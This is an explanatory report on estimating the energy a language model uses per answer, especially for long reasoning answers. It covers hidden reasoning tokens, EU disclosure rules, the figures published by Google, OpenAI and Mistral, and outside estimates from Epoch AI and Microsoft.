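where $e$ is the energy per token, $T$ the tokens per attempt and $a$ the share of problems solved, for the larger model ($L$) and the student ($S$). If the student's energy per correct answer is as high as the larger model's, the denominator is zero or negative and no amount of use will repay the cost of making it. This applies to the distilled Llama model with the 51-fold disadvantage on general knowledge questions.

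Take the same 10 kWh of extra production energy and the same 0.27 and 0.68 joules per token. Suppose that the larger model writes 5,000 tokens per attempt and solves 80% of the problems, so it uses 3,400 joules per attempt and 4,250 per correct answer. Three hypothetical students compare as follows:

| Student's tokens per attempt | Share solved | Energy per correct answer | Correct answers to break even | Problems to break even if the larger model retries failures |
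|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 80% | 1,688 J | 14,000 | 26,000 |
| 7,500 | 60% | 3,375 J | 41,000 | 2.4 million |
| 10,000 | 60% | 4,500 J | never | never |

The last column is for a user who can check the student's answers and sends every problem it fails to the larger model. Each of those problems requires energy for both attempts. The student saves energy only if the percentage of problems it solves is higher than its energy per attempt as a percentage of the larger model's. The student in the second row solves 60% of the problems and uses 59.6% as much energy per attempt as the larger model, so it saves just 15 joules per problem.

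## Why can outsiders not measure a proprietary model?

A user of a proprietary model can see its output, the response time, the bill and sometimes a token count. To convert these into watt-hours, they would also need to know the model's size, the chips it runs on and how many other requests those chips are handling. Developers rarely publish any of this. Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *This Is Taking Too Long* that time is the only relevant quantity an outsider can measure directly.

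### What the user cannot see

The number of active parameters probably affects energy use most. The total number matters too, because it affects how many chips the model needs and how many requests can share them. The developer also chooses the precision of the weights and whether to use speculative decoding, which can't be detected from the model's output text.

Outsiders also do not know the type of chip, the batch size, the utilisation (the share of the chip's capacity that does useful work) or how much idle capacity the company keeps for busy periods. Batch size and utilisation change from minute to minute, so the same prompt can use different amounts of energy at different times.

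Before a request reaches the model, the service may find part of it in a cache or route it to a smaller model under the same product name. Users usually can't see the routing, but they can see some of the caching. For example, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread started by meharaz733 on OpenAI's developer forum, includes an example bill that lists 2,000 of 2,500 input tokens as cached. A company may also publish the average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of all its data centres, but a user doesn't know which one handled the request.

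Public weights remove only some of these unknowns. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 commercial services that run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The fastest produced text 12 times as fast as the slowest. Estimated energy per token differed by a factor of 3.4, and estimated energy per correct answer by a factor of 6.2. The paper calculated these energy estimates from the chips' rated power, an assumed utilisation (70% unless the company disclosed one) and a regional PUE. The absolute values, 6 to 38 joules per correct answer, look far too low. Yang and Armour measured about 5,400 joules for the same model on competition mathematics. The ratios are therefore more useful than the absolute values, although they also depend on the assumptions.

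Gao and colleagues also detected lower precision by comparing each service's output probabilities with those of a full-precision copy. The six services sold as FP8 or "Turbo" stood out clearly, and they also scored 9 points lower on AIME 2025. The comparison needs a trustworthy copy. For a proprietary model, the only reference is the developer's own service, so a developer that had always served the model in FP8 would pass.

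### Hidden reasoning tokens

Developers who use a model's API usually get a count of the output tokens, but chat app users usually don't. The three largest American AI companies don't show either group their models' full reasoning.

OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning tokens but reports their exact number and bills them as output, according to *Reasoning models*, its documentation for GPT-5.5. Developers can request a summary of the reasoning. In the documentation's example response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so counting only the visible text would underestimate the total by a factor of about seven. Reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

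Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the company returns either a summary of the model's reasoning or an empty field, which is the default on its newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic bills for all the thinking tokens either way, so the billed count doesn't match the visible text. A different model writes the summary, and customers aren't charged for those tokens, so even an accurate count of the billed tokens leaves out some of the computation. Asking the model to write its reasoning into the answer instead may lead to a refusal.

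Google also returns summaries of Gemini's reasoning, although the thinking limits that developers set apply to the raw reasoning. The Korean edition of its guide, *Gemini 생각*, adds that the summary may be empty and that each step comes with an encrypted record of the reasoning. Gemini's usage data normally include a count of thinking tokens, but in *Batch Prediction*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer reported that batch jobs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite left it out.

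Even where a service reports the count, outsiders have to take it on trust.

### How far the unknowns spread an estimate

Suppose the bill does report an output token count of 10,000. Chung and colleagues measured 0.31 joules of GPU energy per token for a dense 32-billion-parameter model reasoning on a B200, or about 0.01 joules per token for each billion parameters. Scaling this up to a frontier model requires assuming values for at least five unknowns. The last column shows the energy range for the whole answer after each assumption.

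| Unknown | Low | High | High ÷ low | Energy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 400 billion | 4 | 2.8–11 Wh |
| Precision | FP8 (× 0.73) | Two bytes (× 1) | 1.4 | 2.0–11 Wh |
| Chip | B200 (× 1) | H100 (× 1.5) | 1.5 | 2.0–17 Wh |
| Batches | Full (× 1) | Partly filled (× 3) | 3 | 2.0–50 Wh |
| Rest of server, idle machines, building | × 1.7 | × 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.4–135 Wh |

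The energy estimate for an answer whose exact token count is known ranges from 3.4 to 135 Wh, a 39-fold spread. If the token count were unknown and could plausibly be anywhere from 3,000 to 30,000, the spread would widen to about 390-fold.

The parameter counts in the table are guesses. The precision and chip factors come from measurements on open-weight models, with the B200 figure treated as one for two-byte weights. The threefold penalty for partly filled batches is close to the smallest penalty Yang and Armour found when a server handled one request instead of a full load. In the last row, the low value is Google's multiplier, and the high value combines 1.7 for the rest of the server, 1.2 for idle machines and a PUE of 1.3.

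All five unknowns are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. If the errors are independent and each range is equally likely to contain the true value, the ratios $r_i$ combine roughly as

$$\text{combined ratio} = \exp\sqrt{\sum_i (\ln r_i)^2} \approx 6.7$$

This gives a range of about 8 to 56 Wh around the same midpoint, which is still too wide to rank two competing models unless their energy use is very different.

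It may also be wrong to scale energy in proportion to active parameters. That method would put Qwen3-235B-A22B at about 0.33 joules per token on H100s, but Yang and Armour measured roughly 3 joules. Active parameters alone understate the energy use of a large mixture-of-experts model, so if a frontier model has this design, its true figure could be above the table's range.

Some disclosures would help much more than others. Publishing the number of active parameters would cut the 39-fold spread to about 10-fold, while publishing the chip type would cut it only to 26-fold.

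### Why speed does not settle it

The speed at which text appears seems like a way to narrow the range. But a user sees only the speed of their own answer, while the machine's energy is shared among everyone in the batch:

$$\text{energy per token} = \frac{\text{power of the machine}}{\text{speed each user sees} \times \text{requests served at once}}$$

Take the server with eight H100s from the earlier calculation, which draws about 7 kW and reads 26,800 GB from memory per second. Assume one byte per weight, a 3 GB cache for each request and decoding limited only by memory. Three quite different set-ups then deliver 100 tokens per second to each user:

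| Weights read per step | Requests at once | Time per step | Tokens per step, each user | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 GB | 66 | 10 ms | 1 | 1.1 J |
| 220 GB | 16 | 10 ms | 1 | 4.4 J |
| 440 GB, with speculative decoding | 32 | 20 ms | 2 | 2.2 J |

A 10,000-token answer takes 100 seconds in all three cases, but it uses 3, 12 or 6 Wh before cooling. The model with the most weights doesn't use the most energy, because each read of its weights serves more requests and produces two tokens for each. Idle machines and cooling add to the energy without changing the speed.

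Extra information can rule out some combinations. Krupp and colleagues compare a service's speed with that of local copies of the same models, but they concede they can't confirm which GPUs the service uses.

### What Anthropic's statement about training compute implies

The combined range above also assumes that errors are independent, but outside estimates can share a mistake. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the computation used to train the company's models had typically been too high. He reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations.

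This matters for inference because people often work out a model's size from its training. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. If $C$ is the total number of operations, $N$ the number of active parameters and $r$ the number of training tokens per parameter, then

$$C \approx 6N \times rN \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \sqrt{\frac{C}{6r}}$$

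At 120 tokens per parameter, an estimate of $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations implies about 650 billion active parameters, while $10^{26}$ implies about 370 billion. Energy estimates based on the larger figure would therefore tend to be too high. However, the estimated size scales with the square root of training compute, so a threefold error in compute produces only a 1.7-fold error in size.

A limit on training compute doesn't determine the model's size, either. With $10^{26}$ operations, a developer could train a model with 530 billion active parameters on 60 tokens per parameter, or one with 170 billion on 600 tokens per parameter. Kaplan's statement also covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more, and it gives no information about chips, batch sizes or the length of the reasoning.

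When outsiders revise their guess of a proprietary model's size, their estimate of its energy use may barely change. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, the user Vladimir_Nesov cut his guess for the Claude Opus 4 models from 650 to 450 billion active parameters. A smaller model at the same price implies a higher profit margin, so to keep the margin realistic he also lowered his assumed hardware utilisation from 0.6–0.7 to about 0.4. Chip time per token is proportional to parameters divided by utilisation, so it hardly changes between the two guesses, and if anything rises by about 12%.

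Outsiders also cannot reliably infer a model's size from its abilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, using Kaplan's data, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. But their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140, so a more capable model is not necessarily larger.

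### What EU law requires

Regulators in the European Union can get some of the missing information. Under the EU AI Act's *Annex XI*, providers of general-purpose models must document each model's architecture, number of parameters, training compute and "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption may base the figure on the computational resources used, so the documented number may be calculated rather than measured.

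Sources disagree about whether this covers everyday use. The annex lists energy among the details of the model's development, and *AI, Climate, and Transparency* (2024), a legal analysis, concludes that the requirement leaves out inference. The analysis calls this omission a significant oversight and proposes an interpretation that would include inference. The news service MLex, in *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026), describes the requirement as covering both training and operations.

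The Commission's voluntary code of practice (reproduced in *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025) commits signatories to keeping this documentation up to date. According to the Green Software Foundation, the code's form covers energy use in training and, where applicable, in inference. Providers can claim an exemption if they lack critical information from the company that supplies their computing or hardware. The foundation considers this exemption a loophole, and it could apply to any developer that rents its computing.

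Even a complete form wouldn't help an ordinary user, because the law doesn't require the provider to publish it. The AI Office, which regulates these models for the Commission, can request the documentation, and so can national authorities.

In April and May 2026, the European Commission consulted developers for a study on measuring AI energy use, including inference, and on a possible energy and emissions label. This may lead to a public measure, but the consultation created no new duty to disclose. The Commission plans to publish only a summary based on aggregated answers, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

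### The argument over secrecy

Companies seldom explain why they withhold energy figures, but they defend secrecy about related matters, mainly on competitive grounds. When the evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Batch sizes and active parameter counts could also help competitors by showing them what makes a model cheap to run.

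Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for hiding reasoning. It doesn't name the misuse in its guide to thinking, but distillation by competitors is an obvious candidate. This is a reason to hide the text but not the token count, which OpenAI reports.

Concern about competitors is a weaker reason to withhold a model's energy use per task than to withhold its design. Many designs lead to the same energy figure, so a competitor couldn't work out the model's size from that figure alone. Combining it with speed and price would narrow the possibilities, so the concern has some basis. A company could reduce the risk by publishing a range or an upper limit, as Kaplan did for training compute.

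People who want disclosure argue that customers can't consider energy use without it. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. Boris Gamazaychikov, who now heads a research company that estimates these differences from outside, told Heatmap he hopes developers who think the estimates are wrong will "prove it with some actual data". *AI, Climate, and Transparency* calls for public access to energy disclosures so that providers compete on efficiency, and recommends reporting cumulative energy at the server level. To compare models, a reader would also need to know how much work each server did.

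An outside auditor with access to the power meters and request logs could check figures for energy per task without publishing the model's design. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a possible precedent. METR saw confidential evidence, published its main conclusions and had the right to disclose whether those conclusions depended on redacted material.

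## What have the developers disclosed?

Three developers have published energy or environmental figures for a single answer from their own services. Google measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. Mistral disclosed the emissions and water use of a typical response, but not its energy use. Bahi's database, dated late October 2026, lists no other company disclosures, but it is a selection, not a complete survey. None of these figures is specifically for reasoning.

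### How Google measured a prompt

Elsworth and colleagues took their measurements in May 2025 on the machines that serve Gemini to the public, and Google published the results that August. They first listed every language model behind the Gemini apps, including supporting models for tasks such as classifying and routing prompts. Google tags its computations with job numbers, so the team could trace each model to the machines that ran it.

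Each machine has a host tray and one or more trays of AI chips. The team read the power of these trays at their power supplies. It also recorded how long each machine sat idle. For each model, the calculation is

$$\text{energy per prompt} = \frac{\sum_{\text{machines, hours}} \text{power} \times \text{time assigned} \times \text{PUE}}{\text{number of user prompts}}$$

The time assigned to a model includes idle time, so the total already covers idle machines. To break down the total, the team calculated idle energy as idle power times idle time, and facility overhead as the machines' energy times (PUE − 1). It subtracted both from the total and divided the rest between the AI chips and the host in proportion to their power. Each measurement covered at least a day, so prompts that fell only partly within the period had a negligible effect.

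| Component | Average across Google's machines (Wh) | Most efficient data centres (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Facility overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Google also reports a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, meant for comparison with benchmarks. It counts only the AI chips, and only in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, where machines are presumably busiest. The full figure is 2.4 times as high because it counts the other components (a factor of 1.7) and includes the less efficient data centres (a factor of 1.4).

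That factor of 1.4 is useful to outsiders, who usually have to guess how fully a company uses its machines. It suggests that Google's average data centre isn't far behind its best ones. But even the best may not run full batches, so the gap between a real service and a benchmark that does could be larger than 1.4.

### What the median hides

To get its figure, Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model and ranked the models from lowest to highest. It then added up the models' prompts in that order until it reached half of the total. The figure is the average for the model at that point, not the median of individual prompts.

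Consider a hypothetical service that answers 100 prompts with three models:

| Model | Prompts | Average energy per prompt | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60 | 0.24 Wh | 14.4 Wh |
| Standard | 30 | 0.5 Wh | 15 Wh |
| Reasoning | 10 | 10 Wh | 100 Wh |

The light model handles the fiftieth prompt, so the median by Google's method is 0.24 Wh. The mean is more than five times as high, at 1.29 Wh, and the reasoning model uses 77% of the energy. If the reasoning model's prompts used 30 Wh each instead of 10 Wh, the mean would rise to 3.29 Wh, but the median would still be 0.24 Wh.

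Averaging within each model hides more variation. Suppose that 57 of the light model's prompts use 0.1 Wh each and the other three use 2.9 Wh each because users asked it to reason. The model's average is still 0.24 Wh, but the median of all 100 prompts would be 0.1 Wh. Google's method can therefore also give a higher figure than an ordinary median.

Google uses a median because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, either by involving many tokens or by going to models whose machines are underused. These outliers vary a lot over time and would shift a mean. Elsworth and colleagues argue that the median better reflects a typical user's impact. It's a fair choice for describing an everyday question, but it doesn't reflect the prompts that matter most for reasoning. Multiplying the median of 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts also wouldn't give the service's total energy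 use.

Elsworth and colleagues don't break the figure down by model or prompt length, or give a separate value for reasoning. They also don't report how many tokens the median prompt involves, so outsiders can't convert the figure into energy per token. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that their paper doesn't precisely define a prompt. The figure also excludes training, which Elsworth and colleagues leave for future work to measure.

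### The 33-fold fall

Google reports that the median prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, 33 times less energy than in May 2024. This implies a median of about 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and a factor of 1.4 to fuller use of the machines, which multiply to roughly 32.

Google lists several techniques that probably reduced energy use, but doesn't estimate how much each one saved. These include mixture-of-experts designs, lower-precision arithmetic, speculative decoding and distillation. The smaller distilled models let Google process more requests per batch without making users wait longer. The company reduces idle time by moving models between machines as demand changes.

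The way Google calculates the median makes the fall harder to interpret. In the example above, suppose 11 prompts move from the light model to the standard one. The light model then serves 49 of the 100 prompts, so the median jumps from 0.24 to 0.5 Wh, although total energy rises by just 2%. The reverse can happen when a company moves users to a lighter model. If Google did this between the two dates, those users' prompts did use less energy, but no single model became 33 times more efficient. Energy use for reasoning prompts could have changed quite differently.

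Emissions per prompt fell even more, by a factor of 44, partly because Google bought more clean electricity and ran more of the work in places with cleaner power.

### Altman's 0.34 watt-hours

OpenAI's only energy figure comes from *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post by Sam Altman about the future of AI. He wrote in a parenthesis that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second, and 0.000085 gallons of water, about a third of a millilitre.

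Altman did not explain how OpenAI had arrived at either number. It is unclear whether the energy figure covers only the chips or the whole data centre, whether it includes idle machines, and whether it counts queries that generate images. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton dates the post to 10 June 2025 and welcomes a number from the company itself, but notes that a lot of information is missing. Elsworth and colleagues consider the figure impossible to compare with other estimates.

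Altman's figure may be more informative about reasoning than Google's because he gave an average and Google gave a median. If he meant the mean of all queries, it limits how much energy the demanding ones can use, which a median doesn't. If a tenth of all queries used reasoning, they could average at most 3.4 Wh each, even if every other query used nothing, because the overall mean is 0.34 Wh. If 1% used reasoning, the limit would be 34 Wh. Altman didn't give the share, so outsiders can't calculate the actual limit.

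Altman returned to the subject in 2026, but discussed only water. He said on a podcast that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond in California, according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*). He said he was quoting the number from memory and might be wrong.

### Mistral's grams and millilitres

In July 2025, Mistral published a life-cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2. It worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. Two other consultancies reviewed the study. According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), a 400-token response from its assistant Le Chat causes emissions of 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and uses 45 millilitres of water. The figures include the manufacture of the servers, but not the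 user's device.

Mistral's is the only one of the three disclosures that gives the length of the answer, 400 tokens. Mistral didn't publish the energy used in watt-hours, which would have let outsiders roughly estimate the energy per token. Emissions are a poor substitute, because the energy estimate then depends on how clean the electricity was and how much of the total came from manufacturing. If all 1.14 grams came from very clean electricity, at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the response used 23 Wh. If half came from manufacturing and the electricity caused 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, it used 1.4 Wh. Mistral reports that GPU manufacturing accounts for a significant portion of the impact, but says it had to approximate this part because nobody has published a reliable inventory.

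Google's 0.03 grams per prompt and Mistral's 1.14 aren't directly comparable because the companies count emissions differently. Google uses a market-based method, which credits it for the clean electricity it buys, while Mistral uses a location-based method, which reflects the local grid. Google's average for 2024 was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour by the market-based method and 345 by the location-based one. Using the higher value would raise Google's figure to about 0.09 grams per prompt and reduce the gap from 38-fold to about 12-fold. The remaining difference may come from the models, the length of the answers, the local grids or what each study counted, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

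Mistral also reports 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water for the model as a whole. It labels these totals the footprint of training but also describes them as the model's impact after 18 months of use. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, considers the report the best data available from a major lab but complains that it doesn't separate energy for training from energy for use.

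### Who has published nothing

Anthropic has not published any energy figure for its Claude models. Earth911's *Your AI Carbon Footprint* reported in March 2026 that there were also no published figures for Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok, Perplexity or Apple. Bahi's list of company disclosures includes none from Meta or DeepSeek.

| Developer | Energy per answer | Other figures per answer |
|---|---|---|
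| Google | 0.24 Wh, median text prompt, with method | Emissions and water |
| OpenAI | 0.34 Wh, average query, no method | Water |
| Mistral | None | Emissions, water and materials |
| Anthropic | None | None |
| Microsoft | None | None |
| xAI | None | None |
| Meta | None in Bahi's list | None in Bahi's list |
| DeepSeek | None in Bahi's list | None in Bahi's list |

Some of these companies are more open about their total footprint. Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft publish company-wide emissions, while Anthropic and OpenAI have published neither emissions figures nor a sustainability report. In Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026), the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao ranks Meta first for transparent environmental reporting, Google and Microsoft roughly tied for second,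 and Amazon last. A company can rank first for this reporting without disclosing how much energy its models use per answer.

Google doesn't seem to have updated its figure. Its sustainability page *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, which cites results from 2025, still gives the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025. Google calls the comparison a "point-in-time analysis", says that nobody has independently verified it, and warns that energy per prompt will change with new models and user behaviour. The published highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) include no newer value. In November 2026, *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) still discussed the water figure from the original study, which researchers criticise for omitting the water that power plants use.

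Google's total electricity use rose from 31 terawatt-hours (trillion watt-hours) in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to company figures cited in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (Joshi, 2026). Joshi blames generative AI for most of the increase, but typical text prompts can explain very little of it. Even 2.5 billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each, Google's figure for the median prompt, would use only 0.22 terawatt-hours a year, less than 2% of the increase. The rest could come from training, longer reasoning and agentic tasks, images and video, or services unrelated to AI. The median-prompt figure can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

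## What can be calculated from assumed model size and hardware?

Outsiders can estimate a proprietary model's energy use by assuming its size, the chips it runs on and how much of their capacity the company uses. The best-known estimates for an ordinary chatbot answer were about 3 Wh in 2023 and have been about 0.3 Wh since 2025. The newer methods give about 6 Wh for a 10,000-token reasoning answer, but using published data on server speeds can change that estimate to below 2 Wh or above 20 Wh.

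### The 3 watt-hours of 2023

The older figure, 3 Wh per exchange, comes from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (De Vries, 2023), a commentary in *Joule*. One of its two derivations multiplies Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten, because Alphabet's chairman had said that an exchange with a language model could cost ten times as much as a keyword search. But the chairman was talking about money, and Google's figure was 14 years old.

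The other calculation starts from an estimate of OpenAI's servers. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, calculated for the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers, each with eight A100s (the GPU generation before the H100), to answer 195 million requests a day. De Vries assumed 6.5 kW per server:

$$\frac{3{,}617 \times 6.5\ \text{kW} \times 24\ \text{h}}{195\ \text{million requests}} \approx 2.9\ \text{Wh}$$

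He called this a maximum, because it assumes that every server draws full power day and night. It doesn't include cooling.

Patel and Ahmad had no access to OpenAI's servers either. They assumed a dense model with 175 billion parameters, 13 million daily users who each got 15 responses, and hardware that sat idle half the time. They also assumed that an average response was 2,000 tokens long, which now looks like the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI cites a large set of chatbot conversations in which responses averaged fewer than 270 tokens.

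De Vries also cited a measured average of 3.96 Wh per request for the open-weight model BLOOM. But BLOOM ran on a lightly used research cluster without batching, so the measurement was poor support for a figure about ChatGPT.

### Epoch AI's calculation, step by step

In February 2025, Epoch AI redid the estimate for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, starting from the number of arithmetic operations needed to generate an answer. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition.

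| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 400 billion in total, a quarter of them used for each token | 100 billion |
| Operations per token | 2 per active parameter | 200 billion |
| Operations per answer | 500 output tokens | 100 trillion |
| Chip time at peak speed | An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second | 0.1 seconds |
| Actual chip time | 10% of peak speed | 1 second |
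| Energy | 1,500 watts per GPU for the server and building, at 70% of maximum power | 1,050 joules, or 0.3 Wh |

The one second is the answer's share of a GPU's time. The user waits longer, because the GPU works on many answers at once.

Epoch AI deliberately favoured high values. Its best guess for GPT-4o was 200 billion total parameters, and 500 tokens is nearly twice the average response length in the conversations it cites. With other plausible assumptions, its estimates ranged from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

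Epoch AI's estimate is a tenth of de Vries's 2023 figure. Epoch AI assumes answers a quarter as long, which accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from energy per token, which is 2.1 joules in Epoch AI's estimate and 5.2 in de Vries's, because Epoch AI assumes a newer chip, a smaller active model and lower power use.

Epoch AI's main argument for 10% utilisation was that chips reach 30 to 50% of peak speed in training and less in inference, where memory access slows them down. It also looked at companies selling access to the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. At full speed, an H100 rented for $2 an hour could generate a million tokens for 22 cents, but the companies charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit and GPU rental was their only cost, their chips ran at about 6% of peak speed.

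That check used the H100's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice the 16-bit speed used in the energy calculation. If GPT-4o also ran in 8-bit arithmetic at 10% of peak, generating the answer would use 0.15 Wh.

### The same calculation for 10,000 tokens

For a reasoning answer of 10,000 tokens from a model of the same size, only the token count changes:

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{11} \times 10{,}000}{0.1 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \times 1{,}050\ \text{W} \approx 21{,}000\ \text{J} \approx 5.9\ \text{Wh}$$

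The estimate depends most on the assumed utilisation. Generating the answer takes 2 Wh at 30% of peak speed and 24 Wh at 2.5%. An error in the parameter count changes the estimate proportionally, but an outsider can at least compare the model with others of known size. The utilisation figure has to account for batch size, memory traffic, delays between chips and everything else that the operation count omits.

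*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that going from one request at a time to 64 on one H100 cut GPU energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47 for the same model. Switching from a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 32 billion raised energy per token by a factor of only 2.7 to 3.0.

The threefold increase also shows that energy isn't strictly proportional to size, although the calculation assumes it is. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) describes a simplified estimator with the same weakness. It assigns the same energy per token to any two models with equal parameter counts, whatever their architecture.

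### Microsoft's simulation

Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to avoid guessing the utilisation. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, they replaced the operation count with the published throughput of open-weight models:

$$\text{energy per query} = \text{PUE} \times \frac{\text{server power} \times \text{output tokens}}{\text{throughput}}$$

The standard server has eight H100s, runs models in FP8 and draws at most 10.2 kW. The simulation used 10,000 random combinations of output length, server power and PUE. Power was centred on 70% of the maximum, and PUE mostly fell between 1.05 and 1.40. Every query had 500 input tokens, and the median output was 300 tokens for ordinary answers and 5,000 for long ones.

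Three open-weight models, each with more than 200 billion total parameters, served as proxies for frontier models: Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra 253B and DeepSeek-R1. The first two are dense, while R1 has only about 37 billion active parameters.

One case is easy to work by hand. The study's supplement lists a throughput of 3,662 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B with 500 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. At 70% of maximum power and a PUE of 1.2, the answer uses

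$$1.2 \times \frac{7{,}140\ \text{W} \times 2{,}000}{3{,}662\ \text{tokens/s}} \approx 4{,}700\ \text{J} \approx 1.3\ \text{Wh}$$

The supplement has a second benchmark for the same model and lengths, at 2,050 tokens per second. At that throughput, the answer uses 2.3 Wh.

Across all draws, Oviedo and colleagues estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for ordinary answers, with half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Long answers had a median of 3.91 Wh, with half between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. An earlier version of the study, *Energy Use of AI Inference*, gave slightly higher medians of 0.34 and 4.32 Wh.

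These figures include the server and the building but not idle machines. For a whole service, Oviedo and colleagues multiply by 1.31 to allow for uneven demand, spare servers and networking. With this adjustment, a billion ordinary queries a day use 0.73 gigawatt-hours (GWh, a billion watt-hours). The mean before the adjustment is 0.56 Wh per query, well above the median, because a minority of long answers raises the average.

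If a tenth of the queries are long, the total rises to 1.7 GWh. Those queries account for about 60% of the energy and average roughly 8 Wh each, twice their median. In *Energy use of AI inference*, Mytton expects their share to change significantly as agents spread and thinking becomes the default.

### Why the choice of throughput matters so much

At the higher throughput, a 10,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B would use 6.5 Wh, close to the 5.9 Wh from Epoch AI's method. The agreement is partly luck, because two differences cancel out. Llama has four times as many active parameters as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o, but it ran in the benchmark at nearly four times the assumed utilisation.

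Energy use is harder to calculate for DeepSeek's models because published throughputs for the same architecture differ widely. The table uses the Microsoft formula to estimate the energy for a 10,000-token answer, assuming the same power per GPU and a PUE of 1.2 throughout.

| Model and source of throughput | Tokens per second per GPU | Share of 16-bit peak speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, study's supplement | 458 | 37% | 6.5 Wh |
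| DeepSeek-R1, study's supplement | 130 | 1% | 23 Wh |
| DeepSeek's own service | 1,850 | 14% | 1.6 Wh |

The last throughput comes from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a post by the developers of the serving software SGLang. They reproduced DeepSeek's methods on 96 H100s and reached 2,785 tokens per second per GPU in decode, with 2,000-token inputs. Spreading the model's experts over many more GPUs meant each GPU stored fewer weights and had room for batches four times as large.

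By these figures, R1 uses either more than three times as much energy as Llama 3.1 405B or a quarter as much, and the parameter count isn't enough to determine which.

The lower throughput may still be realistic for a service that promises fast answers. In the SGLang tests, each user waited about 100 milliseconds per token, so a 10,000-token answer would take about 17 minutes. In SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, each GPU produced 116 tokens per second when every user was guaranteed 30 tokens per second, but only 25.7 when every user was guaranteed 100. These tests used long prompts of 8,000 tokens, so the 4.5-fold drop is more informative here than the absolute values.

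### How well the estimates match measurements

Oviedo and colleagues compared their results with measurements of the same models, which they converted to H100s and FP8 where necessary.

| Model | Simulated median | Measured, after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.06 Wh | 0.11 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 Wh | 0.04 and 0.05 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.39 Wh | 0.21 Wh in two studies |
| DeepSeek-R1, long answers | 10.6 Wh | 20.9 Wh |

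The simulated medians are within about a factor of two of the measurements. Most of the measurements cover only the GPUs, so the simulated values, which cover whole servers, should be higher, as they are for the two Llama models. The study also counts Google's and OpenAI's disclosed figures as matches, since both fall between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The upper limit of that range is nearly four times the lower one, so a match is easy to get, and neither company gave the length of its answers.

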